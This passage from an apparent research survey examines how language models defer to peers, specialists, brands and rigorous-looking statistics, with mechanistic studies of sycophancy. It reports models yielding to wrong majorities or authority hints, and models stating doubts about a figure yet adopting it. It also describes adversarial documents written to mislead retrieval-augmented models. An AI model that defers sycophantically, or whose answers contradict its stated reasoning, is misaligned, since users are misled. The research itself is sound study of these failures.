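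Soffer and colleagues again found an effect in the same direction when they replaced the groups with a credential. Models followed peers described as "safety-aligned" 19.6% of the time and peers described as lacking that credential 6.2% of the time. This 13.4-point gap is larger than the average 9.1-point gap between own-group and other-group majorities. Being safety-aligned is weaker evidence than expertise, though, because it doesn't imply skill at logic or chemistry.

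Models from the same family probably share more mistakes than models from different families. If both groups are equally accurate, agreement among GPT models should therefore usually be stronger evidence for a Llama model than agreement among other Llama models. The tested models instead leaned toward giving more weight to their own family, although the increase was not statistically significant.

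Colours produced the largest gap, although they carry no information about accuracy. A model might assume that an experimenter who mentions two groups has a reason, such as giving them different materials, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. Reluctance to follow the other colour helped here only because every majority was wrong. A model that rejects the other group whatever it says would do worse when that group is right.

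The results with an ally are the hardest to justify, because one additional peer giving the correct answer should have made the wrong answer less attractive. An ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference. Conformity to the wrong answer rose to 21.4% when the majority was from the model's own group and the ally was from the other, and fell to 5.2% when the groups were reversed. The ally may have acted mainly by drawing attention to the division between the groups.

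Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity when there were no groups, and shrank the differences between groups when there were. This is partly because models solve more of the questions when they reason, which leaves fewer cases in which peers could sway them. But the ratio of own-group to other-group conformity also fell, from 2.2 to 1.4, so reasoning reduced the bias itself. A small group effect remained for the arbitrary colours (8.0% against 4.8%). An ally from the model's own group still reduced conformity to a majority from the other group, to 3.9%.

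### Whether prestige makes revision more selective

Deference to experts would be useful if it led models to change mainly their wrong answers. Tang and Lin tested this in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (November 2026). Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. Each model then reconsidered each answer under three separate conditions: with no disagreement, after "another assistant" disagreed, and after an assistant specialised in the field disagreed. The other assistant gave the opposite answer without reasons.

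Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the rate at which the model changes right answers and b the rate at which it changes wrong ones. Accuracy changes by (1 − a)b − ah, so reconsidering helps only if

b/h > a/(1 − a).

A model that starts at 90% accuracy must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one if revising is to make it more accurate. When a specialist disagreed, the two open-weight models were four to six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and the three proprietary models were at most about three times as likely. All five became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

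These losses come from disagreement as a whole, not just from the specialist label. The label's own effect is the difference between the results with the specialist and those with the anonymous assistant. Because each question has only two answers, we can calculate how many extra corrections and mistakes the label caused per 100 questions from the changes in reversals and accuracy that Tang and Lin report.

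| Model | Additional corrections | Additional mistakes | Net effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.9 | 6.0 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 4.5 | −3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.1 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.3 | −2.1 | +2.4 |

For GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, about seven in eight of the additional changes were mistakes. Random changes would produce about the same share, since most of the first answers were right. The label therefore made these two models change their answers more often but not more selectively. Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral-7B were more selective, though the net effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash deferred less often when the source was labeled a specialist, perhaps because the label prompted it to reread the excerpt.

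The prompts in this comparison also contained different amounts of filler text. A cleaner test used no filler and gave the specialist and the anonymous assistant the same two-sentence argument. Labeling the source as a specialist raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At least three quarters of each model's additional reversals were mistakes, so Claude Sonnet 4 did not show the better selectivity it had shown in the earlier comparison.

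The effect was smaller in four newer models, averaging 2.0 points across Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5. Most of their additional answer changes were also mistakes, but these involved only a few questions per model. In a separate test without arguments, Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to meet the break-even condition, and it hardly ever changed its answer.

The losses don't prove that the models trusted specialists too much, because the specialist in this experiment contradicts every answer and so is right only when the model is wrong. If the model is right 88% of the time, the specialist is right 12% of the time. A genuine specialist who is right 95% of the time and makes independent errors would disagree with the model on about 16% of questions and be right in 72% of those disagreements, so a model that deferred would gain accuracy. The experiment shows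 how much damage a false expert can do, but the right amount of deference depends on how common false experts are.

Models did respond to added statements about the specialist's reliability. Adding "but they may be wrong" reduced Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate from 7.8% to 1.4%, while claiming a good track record raised it only to 8.8%. Any expert may be wrong, so such a large drop suggests the model responded more to the doubtful tone than to new information. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell less with the caveat, from 13.6% to 9.2%, and rose to 15.2% with the track record.

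### Choosing items by brand

Agents that search on a user's behalf also decide which articles, products and hotels the user sees. For each of 3,855 news events, Khan and colleagues gave models three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles they chose. They chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

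Outlets differ in reliability, so a preference among them isn't necessarily a mistake. A mistake is easier to identify when the user has stated what they want. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers to 12 models in October 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. The agents searched the web and selected from up to ten results at a time. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met.

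The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and rotated every list so that each item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. Ten preferred Booking.com, for example, while half avoided Expedia.

One comparison used pairs of items in which one met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted only the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. Agents selected the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from an avoided one. They selected it 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when the model had no clear preference about either site. These figures are medians across models and types of request.

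The contrast between 68% and 2% overstates the effect of the site's name. Song and colleagues classified sites as preferred or avoided based on the agents' choices in the same searches, so a site could count as preferred and win these comparisons because its results had better descriptions or reviews. Among the most common sites, the median preference was 15 points in favour or 18 against. Hiding the names and web addresses narrowed the preference by about 6 points in each direction, so much of it probably came from the items themselves.

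Swapping the site names between two items, with the rest of their text unchanged, isolates the effect of the name. Models were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose the same product under a preferred shop's name than under an avoided one's. The effect was 9 to 21 points for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, though the hotel effect was not statistically significant for every model.

Some of the agents' preference for certain shops is a reasonable response to missing information. When a user set a price limit and a listing gave no price, agents sometimes chose a shop because it usually has low prices. The researchers then added the same acceptable price to both products, which should have removed the need to guess. Tulu-3-8B's choice of the preferred shop fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, so missing prices explained most of its preference. Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%, so its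 preference must have had other causes.

Training can produce such a preference even if nobody intends it. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on examples in which one shop in each pair had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. When each shop had the better product in half the training examples, the models showed no preference. The shop's name was evidence of quality in the 80% training examples, and the models kept using it when it was no longer informative.

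## Trust in claims that look rigorous

An unfamiliar source with no track record can still earn trust by how it presents a claim. A page that explains its data collection method and gives a margin of error looks more reliable than one that only states a number. It often is more reliable, but anyone can attach an impressive method to a false claim.

An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), paired disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that gave different answers. The results suggested that models of the time relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored scientific references and a neutral tone, which matter to human readers.

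*Trust, but Don't Verify*, the June 2026 study that introduced the Source Preference Index, found almost the opposite. A description of a suitable method led models to side with one analyst against three other sources, often even when the analyst's statistics could not be right. The models were newer, which may explain part of the difference. The features also differ, because references point to other people's work, while a method explains where the source's own number came from.

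### One analyst against three other sources

The study simulates a workplace chat. In one version, a venture capital team wants to know a company's customer retention rate. A partner gives a gut feeling, a colleague passes on one figure from a bank and another from one of the company's customers, and an analyst reports the result of a model. The team then asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. The other two versions concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of an infection in a county.

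The researchers presented the analyst's estimate in six ways. In the venture capital version, these were:

| Presentation | What the analyst mentions besides the estimate |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A "churn model", with no details |
| Valid method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts |
| Valid method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Valid method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a tiny p-value |
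| Unsuitable method | Technical terms from a procedure that doesn't fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same terms, with a measure of statistical fit |

The researchers also varied which sources gave high or low figures, whether a source had a possible conflict of interest, and whether the partner's message signalled seniority. This produced 2,304 combinations per version, each run 20 times. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

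On the Source Preference Index, a model scores 0 if it gives the average of the other three sources and 1 if it gives the analyst's figure. Suppose the partner says 85%, the bank 82% and the customer 80%, for an average of 82.3%, while the analyst says 49%. If the model answers 53.5%, the index is

(53.5 − 82.3)/(49 − 82.3) ≈ 0.86.

A model that simply averaged all four figures would answer 74%, for an index of 0.25.

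When the other three sources all opposed the analyst, backing the analyst's claim with a valid method and valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 over a bare claim. The increase ranged from 0.24 for Qwen to 0.67 for OLMo. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018, and signs of seniority had no effect on average.

A general bias towards the majority can't explain this result. According to the paper, models are easiest to manipulate when there is no consensus to anchor them, but in this condition the analyst often prevails even though the other three sources agree closely with one another.

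That much weight may be right when the statistics are valid. The best way to combine independent, unbiased estimates is to weight each in proportion to 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. The analyst's interval of 72–78% implies a standard error of about 1.5 points. If each of the other figures has a standard error of 10 points, the analyst should get 93% of the weight, so an index of 0.86 would be slightly too low. There is no exact benchmark because the models aren't told how accurate the other sources are. The impossible statistics are a better test of whether models give too much weight to a claim that looks rigorous.

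### The effect of impossible statistics

*Trust, but Don't Verify* reports that, overall, impossible statistics had about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones had. An example of an impossible statistic is a 75% retention rate with a confidence interval of 74.97–75.03% from a simple random sample of 2,400 accounts. A sample of that size would give an interval of roughly 73.3–76.7%, and the narrower interval would require about 8 million accounts.

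The three versions differ greatly, and a second measure in the study shows this more clearly than that average does. It records how much the model's estimate changes when each of the four sources switches between its high and low figures. The analyst's share is the change caused by the analyst's figures, divided by the total for all four sources. The table averages the shares that the paper reports for the six models. The last row shows what the share would be if a model simply averaged the four figures.

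| Analyst's share of total influence (%) | Venture capital | Marketing | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 23 | 39 | 37 |
| Unsuitable method, with or without statistics | 29–31 | 37–41 | 47–50 |
| Valid method | 42 | 64 | 65 |
| Valid method, valid statistics | 60 | 77 | 74 |
| Valid method, impossible statistics | 47 | 79 | 79 |
| Simple average of the four figures | 19 | 22 | 33 |

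In marketing and public health, the analyst had slightly more influence with impossible statistics than with valid ones. In venture capital, adding impossible statistics to the valid method raised the analyst's influence by only 5 points, compared with 18 for valid statistics. For Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, impossible statistics added at most one point, though these models still trusted the analyst's method.

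The researchers also asked models to name the most credible source without giving an estimate, to check that they weren't just repeating a precise-looking number. In the venture capital conversation, Opus 4.5 named the analyst 94% of the time when the message had a valid method and no statistics, 98% with valid statistics and 52% with impossible ones. When asked for the least credible source, it never named the analyst when the statistics were valid, but did so 31% of the time when they were impossible. So it penalised the analyst for impossible statistics, but not consistently. In the marketing conversation, every model named the analyst as most credible every time, despite the impossible statistics.

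Pooling the three versions can hide the fact that a model discounts flawed claims in some of them. For Opus 4.5, replacing valid statistics with impossible ones lowered the analyst's share by 12 points in venture capital but raised it by 3 in marketing and 9 in public health, so the changes cancel out.

### Finding the flaw when asked

The models often found the flaw when they saw the analyst's claim by itself and the prompt asked them to review it for statistical problems. Opus 4.5, for example, calculated the correct width of the retention interval and said the reported one was about 50 times too narrow. The models almost always found this flaw, but they rarely found one of the two subtler flaws.

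Failing to account for a flaw shows a gap between recognizing it and using that knowledge only if the model can find the flaw when asked. This gap, which also appeared with track records, is therefore clearest in the venture capital version, where models discounted the impossible statistics most.

The other two flaws are also debatable. In the marketing experiment, which covered 14 regions, the flaw is a p-value of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual result with all of them can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or 0.00029. But nothing in the message indicates that the analyst used that test or split the regions evenly, and other tests can produce smaller p-values. The public health flaw is a correlation of 0.97. The researchers put the ceiling for such data at about 0.75 and the highest published value at about 0.87.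 A reader who doesn't know this should find 0.97 more convincing than the 0.71 in the valid version, which may be why the analyst's influence rose.

The review prompt also made all the models raise concerns about every valid claim, so criticism alone couldn't separate good statistics from bad. The researchers therefore counted a detection only when the model named the specific flaw. Another model made these judgments, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with 95.

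### Doubting a figure and still relying on it

Models sometimes pointed out the flaw during the main task and sided with the analyst anyway. In one venture capital trial, Opus 4.5 described the interval as "extraordinarily narrow" and the p-value as suspiciously precise. It then called the analyst's figure the "most methodologically rigorous despite the suspiciously tight confidence interval" and answered 75%, for an index of 1. In a public health trial, it suggested that the correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting, then cited the same correlation as a reason to trust the analyst.

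These are selected examples, and measuring how common the pattern is depends on another automated judge. In a sample of 100 reasoning traces, a human saw the model question the analyst in 24, and the judge missed 11 of those. The judge also reported questioning in 8 traces where the human saw none. GPT-5.4's reasoning was not available for this analysis.

A model might have ordinary reasons for using a figure it has questioned. The retention flaw concerns only the precision of the estimate. If the analyst had data on 2,400 accounts and only misreported the interval, 75% would still be a good estimate, and better evidence than a partner's gut feeling. Qwen reasoned roughly this way in one trial, suggesting a reporting error and then continuing as if the interval were correct.

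The format also left the models little room to express doubt. They had to give one number, where a careful person might answer "75%, but check the analyst's calculation first". The study scores only the number, so a model that doubts the interval but finds no better source may get the same score as one that noticed nothing wrong.

This doesn't justify an index of 1, because an impossible interval should at least raise the probability that the analyst was careless or invented the result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the claim is worthless and the model should use the other sources, and a 70% chance that only the interval is wrong and the analyst deserves 90% of the weight. The index should then be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Models that wrote down their doubts but adopted the analyst's number exactly gave those doubts no weight.

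Reasoning didn't solve the problem. Four of the models can run with or without reasoning, and in both modes their average index with impossible statistics was within 0.03 of the index with valid ones. Without reasoning, the models couldn't work through the statistics first because the required format put the estimate before the explanation. With reasoning they could have, but the comparison pools the three versions, which hides any discount in the venture capital version.

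### What the probes detected

The researchers trained probes to find out what information the models held while forming an estimate. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a model's internal activity. They trained each probe on one version of the conversation and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning the words of a particular message. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

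| What the probe had to distinguish | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid from unsuitable method, both with statistics | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Statistics present from absent, with a valid method | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Valid from impossible statistics | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Both models therefore had a general signal for whether the method suited the task, but the probes found almost no signal for whether the statistics were valid. A more flexible probe did no better on the statistics. The method signal did not just track the number of technical terms, because the unsuitable method had more of them than the valid one in two versions and fewer in the third.

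The weak result for statistics may reflect how different the errors are. An overly narrow interval, a very small p-value and a very high correlation have little in common except that each is wrong, so a probe trained on the first will recognise the others only if the model has something like a general representation of invalid numbers. Within the venture capital conversation, a probe on OLMo separated valid from impossible statistics with an AUC of 0.995. That could mean the model represents the flaw, or only that the two messages contain different digits.

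The researchers also tested whether the analyst's description of the method affected Qwen's answer. They added noise to the model's representation of the description, then restored the original activity one layer at a time. Restoring it in the earlier layers recovered much of the original estimate, so the model was using the description rather than merely storing information about it. The pattern was almost the same for valid and impossible statistics.

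Results from four stages of OLMo's later training suggest that this kind of trust grows as models learn to reason. The difference in index between a valid and an unsuitable method rose from 0.44 after the first stage to 0.61 after the last, with a dip to 0.39 in between. The difference between valid and impossible statistics rose from 0.02 to 0.06. This final difference was small but distinguishable from zero, although the paper describes the ability to tell valid from impossible statistics as absent throughout. The final stages rewarded answers that a program can check, and such problems normally come with correct numbers, so a model can learn to reason well from the figures it is given without learning to doubt them.

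### Whether warnings produce only general scepticism

*Trust, but Don't Verify* tested three instructions added to the system prompt. The first told the model to evaluate all sources critically. The second told it to check that each source's statistics were consistent and flag any that weren't. The third was a checklist of the flaws used in the experiment (precision that doesn't match the sample size, correlations above known limits, and methods that don't suit the study), and it told the model to give less weight to any source that failed a check. The paper concludes that all such prompts produce blanket scepticism instead of selective judgement.

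In some models, the prompts seem to have lowered trust in impossible statistics more than in valid ones, which is the right direction and suggests that the scepticism wasn't completely general. For example, if a prompt lowered the index from 0.8 to 0.6 for valid statistics and from 0.8 to 0.4 for impossible ones, the model would have become too sceptical of good analysis, but the gap between the two would have grown from zero to 0.2. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how often the agent meets each kind of claim.

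Some loss of trust in valid claims was likely in any case. The models criticised every valid claim they were asked to review, so telling them to review claims before weighing them will probably lead them to find faults in valid ones too. The checklist also can't help a model that doesn't know the limits it is supposed to apply.

Prompts to check a claim have had mixed results elsewhere. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), the small model Gemma-4-E2B had to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before it responded. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This is worse than general scepticism, which would have led it to reject more contradictory questions.

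*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) had more success using prompts on commonsense questions whose obvious answer ignores a practical constraint, such as the need to bring a car to the car wash. GLM-5.1 avoided this mistake 25.9% of the time without an added prompt and 43.8% to 57.4% of the time with one of three prompts, including one that made it check the premises step by step. The researchers think the prompts helped because they triggered a check that the models could already do. However, checking whether a plan is physically possible takes only everyday knowledge, while recognising that a correlation in sewage data is too high takes expertise. A reminder is therefore more likely to help with the physical check and, by the same logic, with the retention interval.

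### Misleading health documents

Search results include false claims that look credible, and they rarely include a confidence interval that a model could check. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested how documents containing such claims affect answers to health questions. The study used real documents that expert assessors had labelled helpful or harmful, and adversarial documents that language models wrote to mislead the reader while appearing credible. Some of the adversarial documents reversed a factual claim, and others introduced subtle errors or misleading evidence.

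*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, reports this work on six models along with a second study. Helpful documents raised the share of correct answers to close to 100%, while adversarial documents written from scratch could lower it to close to zero. Those adversarial documents consistently reduced accuracy more than harmful content that people had actually published.

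The models may have treated the invented documents as more credible, but some of the extra damage could also come from relevance, the feature that mattered most in the study by Wan and colleagues. A text written from scratch to defend a false answer can address the question directly, while a real web page may mention it only in passing.

A single helpful document among otherwise adversarial ones substantially improved the models' answers, so minority evidence again had a large effect, this time for the better. The helpful document may have succeeded because it agreed with what the models had already learned about common health questions in training. In the venture capital case, the company was invented, so the models had learned nothing about its retention rate that could support the three sources against the analyst. Amirshahi and colleagues also found that the models resisted misinformation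 about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation, which they suggest is an effect of safety training.

In the thesis's second study, five models judged whether scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours covered by journalists were true. They often reversed their verdict when the document they were shown took the opposite position. Amirshahi takes this as a sign that models follow a document's stance without assessing its credibility. But if a model has no other information about a rumour, it should change its verdict when its only source denies the rumour instead of confirming it. The models' behaviour is harder to defend when they were shown two conflicting documents. Their verdicts were unstable and depended partly on which document came first, although the order was no evidence of which one was right.

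## What happens inside the model when evidence conflicts

Behavioural experiments show which answer a model gives after reading conflicting reports, but not how it produces that answer. With open-weight models, researchers can also measure the probability of each possible answer and alter the model's internal state partway through the computation. These methods help show why a model switches to a wrong answer given in the reports, and whether its internal state still encodes the original answer.

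### How a report shifts the odds

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a law for how a report changes a model's answer. Their main tests, published in September 2026, used arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15 and nine Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models with about 4 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the probability of various answers before the model saw any report, showed it a value from a user or a calculator, and recorded the probabilities again. The law is

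log-odds after the report = prior weight × log-odds before the report + push.

The log-odds compare the reported answer with the correct one. The prior weight is how much of its earlier view the model keeps, and the push depends on things like who supplied the report and how they worded it. A Bayesian has a prior weight of 1 because it keeps all of its earlier view and adds the new evidence to it. The nine models had prior weights of 0.20 to 0.65.

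Suppose a model gives its own view a weight of 0.4, and assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.60 and some wrong answer 0.02. The odds of the wrong answer against the correct one are 1 to 30, or −3.40 in log-odds. If a report of the wrong answer adds a push of 1, the model ends at 0.4 × (−3.40) + 1 = −0.36, and the wrong answer gets 41% of the two answers' combined probability. A Bayesian given the same push would end at −2.40, or 8%. Most of the model's shift in log-odds comes from discounting its own view, which would raise the wrong answer's share from 3% to 20% even with no push.

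A weight below 1 can be appropriate, because a model that assigns high probability to its wrong answers should discount its earlier view. The experiments concentrated on problems that a model solved in 10% to 90% of attempts. Where the model had a characteristic wrong answer, it usually gave that answer more probability than the correct one, typically by a factor of 18 to 15,000 depending on the model.

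How much a model should discount its earlier view depends on how overconfident it is, not on who sends the report. But all nine models kept less of their earlier view when the value came from a tool (weights of 0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma-4-E4B kept 60% of its earlier log-odds after a user's report and none after a tool's. A Bayesian who trusted the tool more would give its report more weight and leave the weight on the prior unchanged.

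The measured pushes were between 7 and 36, much larger than the push of 1 in the example. For a Bayesian, the push is the weight that the benchmark gives a source on a question with many options. If a source is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 100 values, that weight is ln 9 + ln 100 = 6.8. The smallest measured pushes could therefore be reasonable for a good calculator. A push of 36 multiplies the odds by about four million billion, which is too much for any calculator quoted in a prompt.

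When several reports arrive in turn, each changes the view the model held after the previous one. In the example, a second report of the same wrong answer, again with a push of 1, would raise that answer's share from 41% to 70%. After five reports, the model's original view would have a weight of 0.4⁵, or about 1%, while a Bayesian would still count it in full. The law therefore predicts that later reports matter more than earlier ones and that a second agreeing report adds less than the first. Kawada and Kellis found both effects, though in most models they were weaker than predicted. Exact repeats of a message added much less than a second, different message. These models discounted the most obvious copies, unlike the models that Schuster and colleagues swayed by showing the same table twice.

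### Why plausible errors persuade most

A low prior weight reduces the advantage that a plausible wrong answer has over a far-fetched one, but doesn't remove it. The table repeats the example with a wrong answer that was fairly plausible under the model's prior.

| Probability of the wrong answer before the report (correct answer: 0.60) | Its share of the two before | After, with weight 0.4 and push 1 | After, for a Bayesian with push 1 |
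|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 41% | 8% |
| 0.30 | 33% | 67% | 58% |

The plausible error starts closer to the correct answer, so the same push takes it further ahead of that answer. Its earlier plausibility would make no difference only at a weight of zero.

Kawada and Kellis sampled each model's answer to a problem 48 times to find its most common wrong answer. They then reported to the model either that answer or a wrong value that it had never produced but that was off by a similar amount. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own wrong answer 65% of the time and the other values 6% of the time. The two 70B Llama models accepted their own wrong answers 99% of the time and the other values 63% to 66% of the time.

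A Bayesian would also find plausible errors more persuasive, so this isn't a fault in itself. It becomes dangerous when the source tends to make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time and reports a wrong answer to which the model had assigned a probability of 0.30. If the source's errors are spread over 100 values, it would rarely report this one by mistake, and the wrong answer's probability should rise to 99.8%. If the source always makes this particular error when it is wrong, the probability should rise only to 82%. An agent that consults a tool or peer built on a similar model is closer to the second case. The prompts didn't specify what kinds of errors the source made, so the experiment can't show whether models would account for shared errors.

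How much harm a wrong report does also depends on how well the model can do without it. On problems that models almost never solved alone, a value that was off by one raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it led them close to the answer. On easier problems, the same kind of report cut accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4%. If a correct report would have raised accuracy on those easier problems to 95%, consulting the source would pay only if it were right more than 74% of the time:

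(76.3 − 22.4)/(95 − 22.4) = 0.74.

Kawada and Kellis estimate that a source that is right 60% of the time and otherwise off by one would help each of the nine models on hard problems and hurt it on easy ones, so no fixed level of trust in such a source is right for every problem.

### Adopting answers the model had rejected

The study claims that models adopt answers they have themselves judged invalid. The evidence comes mainly from logic puzzles called 3-SAT, in which the model must set 8 to 14 variables to true or false so that all 16 to 84 clauses hold. Each clause contains three conditions and holds if at least one of them is met. Checking a proposed solution is straightforward, even when finding one is hard.

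The researchers gave twelve models, including three from the Ministral 3 family, proposed solutions that broke at least one clause. The models returned these invalid solutions as their answers 93% to 100% of the time. When asked in separate requests whether such solutions were valid, eleven models rejected at least 90% of them and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Yet every model still returned 93% to 100% of the solutions it rejected as its answers. Qwen3-32B returned all of the invalid solutions, even though it rejected every one when asked about validity.

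But the two requests also differed in how much working they allowed. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens of working as a checker, but as a solver it had its reasoning switched off and had to reply with only the answer. When the models had to check whole solutions without any working, ten of the twelve did no better than chance at telling valid solutions from invalid ones. So a model that had to answer immediately had probably not worked out that the solution was invalid.

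Returning the proposed solution was also often the model's best option, because the prompt gave it no way to report that it had found no solution. In one of the study's examples, 20 of the 256 possible solutions are valid, so a random guess would be right about 8% of the time. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the puzzles on its own. A model this weak should return the proposed solution unless it has specific evidence that the solution is wrong.

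The physics and biology problems in the study are better evidence that models don't use their own checks. In 34 of the 42 combinations of model and task, whether a model rejected an answer changed how often it adopted that answer by less than one percentage point. When the researchers let the models write out their working before the final answer, ten of the twelve wrote little, a median of at most 33 tokens. Gemma-4-31B wrote more. It adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply at once, 45% in the third of its replies with the least working, and 21% in the third with the most.

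Most of these models therefore seem to check an answer only when asked to, just as the Qwen models used track records consistently only after an explicit instruction. This is a weakness in an agent, but it differs from giving an answer that the model has already identified as wrong.

### How the reported answer takes over

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal state for every position in the text. Researchers can change the state at one position and layer to find out whether that part of the computation affects the answer.

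Kawada and Kellis ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same problem, with a different reported value each time, and copied part of the internal state from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. In the earlier layers, the answer depended mainly on the state at the position of the reported number, but in later layers it depended more on the state where the answer begins. The answer position became the stronger influence about 79% of the way through Llama and 81% of the way through Qwen3-8B. However, patching that position changed which answer was ahead on only 19% of the Llama problems.

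Another test blocked later positions from reading the reported number in the upper-middle layers. This moved Llama's probabilities back close to what they had been with no report. Across seven models, similar blocks removed 39% to 71% of the report's effect. The model's earlier preference was therefore still present and returned when the report had less influence.

The report also changes the model's output mostly by promoting the answer it states, rather than by suppressing the correct one. When the researchers showed Llama the wrong value it typically gives, that value's rank among possible outputs was roughly a thousand times better than when they showed it another value. The correct answer's rank changed by a factor of at most about 2.3.

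Llama gave a number as its answer 86% of the time when the prompt offered it as the answer, but only 33% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an unrelated problem. This result doesn't generalise, because in a Qwen model the unrelated number gained more internal support than one offered as an answer.

### Whether a model that yields keeps its original answer

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, October 2026) tests whether a model that switches to its peers' wrong answer still internally represents the fact that led to its original answer. It uses facts that take two steps. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. After the model answers Madrid, three scripted peers all say Rome, and the model answers again. Nobody in the dialogue mentions Spain. If the model now says Rome, the test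 is whether its internal state still represents Spain.

Ni and Zou used a Jacobian lens, which uses the model's state at a given layer to estimate which words it is likely to produce. They counted how often the unstated premise was among the lens's top 100 words, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated country or city as a control. A score of 1 means the premise is always in the top 100 and the control never is. The table covers only cases where the model gave in, with its earlier answer either visible in the dialogue or hidden.

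| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Premise score | Gave in, answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

All four models represented the premise of the answer they had abandoned, although Llama barely did so when its earlier answer was visible. The premise was readable even when the earlier answer was hidden, so the models must have been able to work it out again from the question. The researchers registered their hypotheses and the layers to examine before running the tests, which makes a chance result less likely.

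This doesn't mean that the models internally represented Madrid as the correct answer, because the question still mentions the Sagrada Familia, and a model could represent Spain without inferring anything from it. The trace was also faint in most models. With the top 10 words instead of the top 100, the score with the answer visible was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the others. On average, the models that adopted the peers' answer also represented a premise associated with it.

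A low score doesn't show that the premise is gone. When a coordinator ordered the models to give a different answer regardless of what they believed, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other three, even though nobody had tried to persuade them of anything. This is apparently because a model that is told what to say doesn't need to work out its own answer.

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (July 2026), Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a misleading hint actively erases the correct answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, each followed by a hint that a person with a certain level of training favoured a particular wrong answer. They trained probes to read the correct letter from the model's internal state when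 there was no hint, then applied the same probes with the hint present. On questions where a physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers, below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters.

The probes can't establish that the model lost the correct answer. Without the hint, the model was about to give the correct letter on these questions, so a probe could have learned to read the model's upcoming answer instead of the correct one. Once the model switched, such a probe would read the hinted letter and score far below chance, whether or not a record of the correct answer survived elsewhere. The researchers trained both simple and more flexible probes, but only on states without the hint. To rule out that the information had only moved, they would need to train new probes on states with the hint.

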